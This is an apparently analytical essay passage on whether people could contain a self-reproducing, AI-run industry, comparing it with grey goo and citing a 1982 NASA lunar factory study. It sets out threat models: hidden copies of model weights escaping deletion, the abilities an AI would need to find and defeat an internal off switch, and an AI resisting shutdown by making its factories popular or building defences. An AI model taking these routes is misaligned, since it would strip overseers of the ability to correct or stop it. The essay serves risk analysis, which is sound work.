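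Von Neumann's machine and bacteria both carry their own descriptions. Destroying every bacterium of a species also destroys its genes, unless someone has recorded them. An industry's description can be stored away from its machines, so it can survive their destruction. The plans for NASA's lunar factory would have fitted on a memory card. At one byte per parameter, an AI model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. If there are 100 hidden copies and investigators have a 95 percent chance of finding each one, the chance that they find them all is about 0.6 percent.

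A description does nothing without a constructor, which for heavy industry means large factories and a supply of chips. People could leave a thousand copies in circulation and still be safe if they controlled every plant that could use them. Grey goo would be harder to contain this way, since a single assembler and a bottle of chemicals might be enough to start again.

The NASA team saw that secret information would be hard to rely on. It considered a "mule" factory, which would make goods quickly but lack some software or process it needed to reproduce. The team expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" to supply the missing piece, and doubted that any government or company could hold back the spread for long. If the missing piece were a lithography machine instead of a file, it would be far harder to smuggle.

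Erasing every copy of the blueprints might not permanently stop an industry from reproducing, because a machine can also reproduce by inspecting itself. *Theoretical Background* describes designs by the computer scientist Richard Laing in which a machine builds an analyser that crawls over it and identifies each component. Engineers do something similar when they take apart a competitor's product. A surviving factory could therefore serve as a record of how to build another, although measuring a chip is much easier than working out how someone made it.

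### Redesign in place of mutation

The Foresight guidelines would have stopped replicators from evolving by making any copying error fatal. That protects against slow change through random errors. *Theoretical Background* lists a different possibility, in which a machine's program changes during its working life and the machine passes the new version to its offspring. An AI that manages factories would do this constantly as part of its job.

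Redesign spreads improvements far faster than mutation does. Suppose a lucky error in one of a thousand factories makes its line grow 10 percent more per generation than the others. Its descendants would need more than 70 generations to equal the rest in number, or more than 70 years at one generation a year. An AI that discovered the same improvement could send it to all thousand factories overnight if it only changed software, or within months if it required new equipment. This would improve existing factories too, whereas a mutation helps only descendants.

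An AI can also set out to overcome a particular obstacle. A population of bacteria adapts to a missing nutrient only if some mutant happens to survive without it. An AI could read about an embargo and start work on a substitute for the embargoed material the same day. This is the strongest reason to think the improvement threshold matters for containment. But the ability to design better machines is separate from the ability to copy them, and a team of human engineers can have only the first.

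Encrypting the plans would be pointless if the AI held the key. Governments could instead require a person to approve and sign every change to a factory's design. The AI might propose thousands of changes a day, so this would slow growth, and the people signing would soon be unable to understand most of what they approved.

Central redesign has a weakness that evolution lacks, because a faulty update could stop every factory at once, while a harmful mutation kills only one line of bacteria. People who could get a message into the update system might shut the industry down this way, so the AI has a reason to test each update on a few factories first, as careful software companies do.

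Selection could still operate without mutation. The NASA team warned that if one machine reproduced at the expense of its other work, machines like it would soon dominate the population. The same could happen among companies. If some owners reinvest all their output and others consume theirs, the first group will eventually own most of the factories, even if nobody planned it.

### Could people always switch it off?

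The NASA team first asked whether anyone could build an off switch that people outside can use and that a self-reproducing machine can't get round by reprogramming or rebuilding itself. The team found no way to guarantee one. It thought that fixing the machine's rules permanently in its circuits wouldn't be enough, because clever software can work around circuits. Leaving the switch out of the machine's description of itself would probably fail too, because the machine could find the switch by inspecting itself.

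So the team turned the question around and asked what is the least sophisticated machine that could discover and defeat a switch inside it. According to *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory*, such a machine would need at least four abilities:

- forming new concepts;
- inspecting itself;
- writing its own programs;
- rebuilding or re-equipping itself, especially if the switch is a physical one.

A machine that lacked any one of these four probably couldn't work out how to prevent its own shutdown. The team left open whether having all four would be enough.

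This threshold of ability does bear on containment, but it differs from von Neumann's. His cellular machine can copy itself but fails on self-inspection, because it can't read the state of an unfamiliar cell. An AI in a data centre could have the first three abilities without being able to make even a simple part such as a screw.

Current AI systems have some of what the list requires. AI Frontiers reports that they have begun to produce original proofs in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. The fourth ability requires the means to handle physical objects, which an automated industry would have by design, because a system that maintains its own mines and factories must be able to take things apart and rebuild them. It would therefore be prudent to assume that an industry able to run without people could also find a switch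 that people had built into it.

A switch outside the industry, at a power plant that people own and guard, is harder for the AI to disable because it has to get past the guards as well as understand the switch. The NASA team expected large factories to generate their power in one place, which would make such a switch practical. Solar power makes that arrangement less likely, since each site can have its own panels and batteries. The team contrasted factories with animals, which make energy in every cell, and an industry with 10,000 separately powered sites is closer to an animal in this respect.

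People might also be able to shut down an AI-run industry but be unwilling to, even if no machine resisted. The NASA team observed that many people would like to turn back the industrial revolution, but that doing so would kill hundreds of millions.

A country could become that dependent within a decade. Suppose an automated sector starts with 1 percent of the country's output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy stays the same size. After three years the sector produces 7 percent of the total, and shutting it down would cause a bad recession. It produces 56 percent after seven years and 91 percent after ten, when a shutdown might cause famine if the sector grows the food. It would be much better to act in the fourth year than in the ninth, but there might be little sign that early that anything was wrong.

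Armies could also come to depend on AI-run industry. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects that once people only get in the way of AI production, every country will rely entirely on an automated military. A government that switched off its industry would then disarm itself, and it might have no human force to make the machines comply.

### Who would want to stop it?

Unlike grey goo, an industry has an owner who profits from it. The NASA team calculated how quickly a replicating factory would repay its investors if it first spent 20 years growing a thousandfold and selling nothing. With 10 percent inflation, a factory whose original annual output was worth only 1 percent of its cost would repay them after eight months of sales. If its original annual output was worth its full cost, repayment would take two days.

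Those figures assume that prices would hold steady while output grows a thousandfold, which they wouldn't. The team warned that flooding a market would lower prices and profits. An owner with no competitors might therefore choose to limit growth, as a monopolist limits output to keep prices high. If several owners competed, any that held back would lose sales to those that expanded.

Governments could overrule the owners, and they sometimes act quickly. AI Frontiers reports that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. But it argues that stopping an industrial explosion would be much harder. If one American state banned the robots, the factories and their profits would move to another state. If the United States and China agreed to stop, they would still have to keep every other country from buying or developing the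 machines, and countries would be tempted to break the ban for as long as it lasted.

An agreement among the countries that make advanced chips would be harder to evade, but it would have to last, and each member would suspect the others of cheating. Jacobstein expected that overly strict treaties would disadvantage only the countries that obeyed them.

Freitas and Merkle quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds on what happens to a country that holds back. Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and German missiles later fell on London "rather than the other way around". This is weak evidence, because the missiles came nearly 70 years after the ban and many things besides one law determined who built rockets first. But it accurately describes what governments fear will happen if they hold back.

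AI Frontiers argues that an automated economy could outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon, while needing no workers to make the weapons and ever fewer soldiers to use them. A small country with such an industry could have more firepower than a much more populous one without it. Forethought likewise thinks that if the growth is fast, the leading country could soon gain a decisive military advantage. A government racing for that advantage would see a pause as a risk of defeat, and would defend its factories against anyone who tried to impose one. Military demand also has no obvious limit, unlike demand for consumer goods such as cars, because an army whose enemy doubles its drones every year will keep needing more.

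The same change could weaken the public's ability to insist on a pause. AI Frontiers compares fully automated states to those that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they don't need them as taxpayers or soldiers. A general strike would achieve little in a country where people did hardly any of the work.

Authority over the factories might be unclear too. The NASA team asked who would own a machine's offspring if one country leased the machine to another and the offspring were made from the second country's soil. The same uncertainty would complicate a shutdown, because the owner might have the codes while the host government controlled the territory, and each could refuse to act without the other.

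### Easier or harder to stop than grey goo?

Much of the evidence suggests that industry is easier to stop than grey goo. An industry that doubles in a year, rather than in the 17 minutes proposed for grey goo, leaves time for inspections, court orders and even elections. People also know where the sites are, and the supply of advanced chips passes through a few companies.

People also wouldn't have to destroy every factory. If they destroyed 99.9 percent of a million factories that could double each year, the remaining thousand would need ten years to recover. Nanomachines that doubled every day would recover in ten days. Cooper and Sweere fear that a single escape of mirror bacteria could be irreversible, because the bacteria would be almost impossible to remove from the environment once they took hold. They add that predators couldn't eliminate the bacteria in a well-mixed population,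 since the predators would starve as their prey became scarce. Surviving factories, however, would be visible and stay in place, and people could keep hunting for them even when few were left.

An automated industry looks harder to stop than grey goo, which everyone would want to destroy. The industry's owners, workers with shares, customers and even generals could all have reasons to protect it, at least until it turned against them. They would give it money, land and legal protection, so it could grow very large before anyone had to stop it by force. An AI trying to avoid a shutdown wouldn't have to hide its factories if it could make them popular.

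The industry could also change the removal rate, R. The model treats R as a capacity that only people have, but if the industry builds the trucks, drones and power stations that people would use against it, R depends on the industry's cooperation. If it builds weapons to defend itself, R falls as N rises. Suppose people can remove 10,000 undefended factories a year, but every doubling of the industry halves that number. After five doublings, they could remove only about 300 a year from an industry 32 times as large. Nanomachines that spend all their resources on copying would have no comparable way to lower R, although the attacker Freitas imagined could design some to fight.

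These two lines of argument mostly describe different times. While people own the chip plants, guard the power supply and can live without the output, they can stop the industry if they decide to, far more easily than they could stop grey goo. Each of those conditions could end separately, at a time that has little to do with when the machines first copy themselves. People may well lose the ability to live without the output first, because several years of successful growth would be enough to cause that, even without a breakthrough in chip-making or a disobedient AI.
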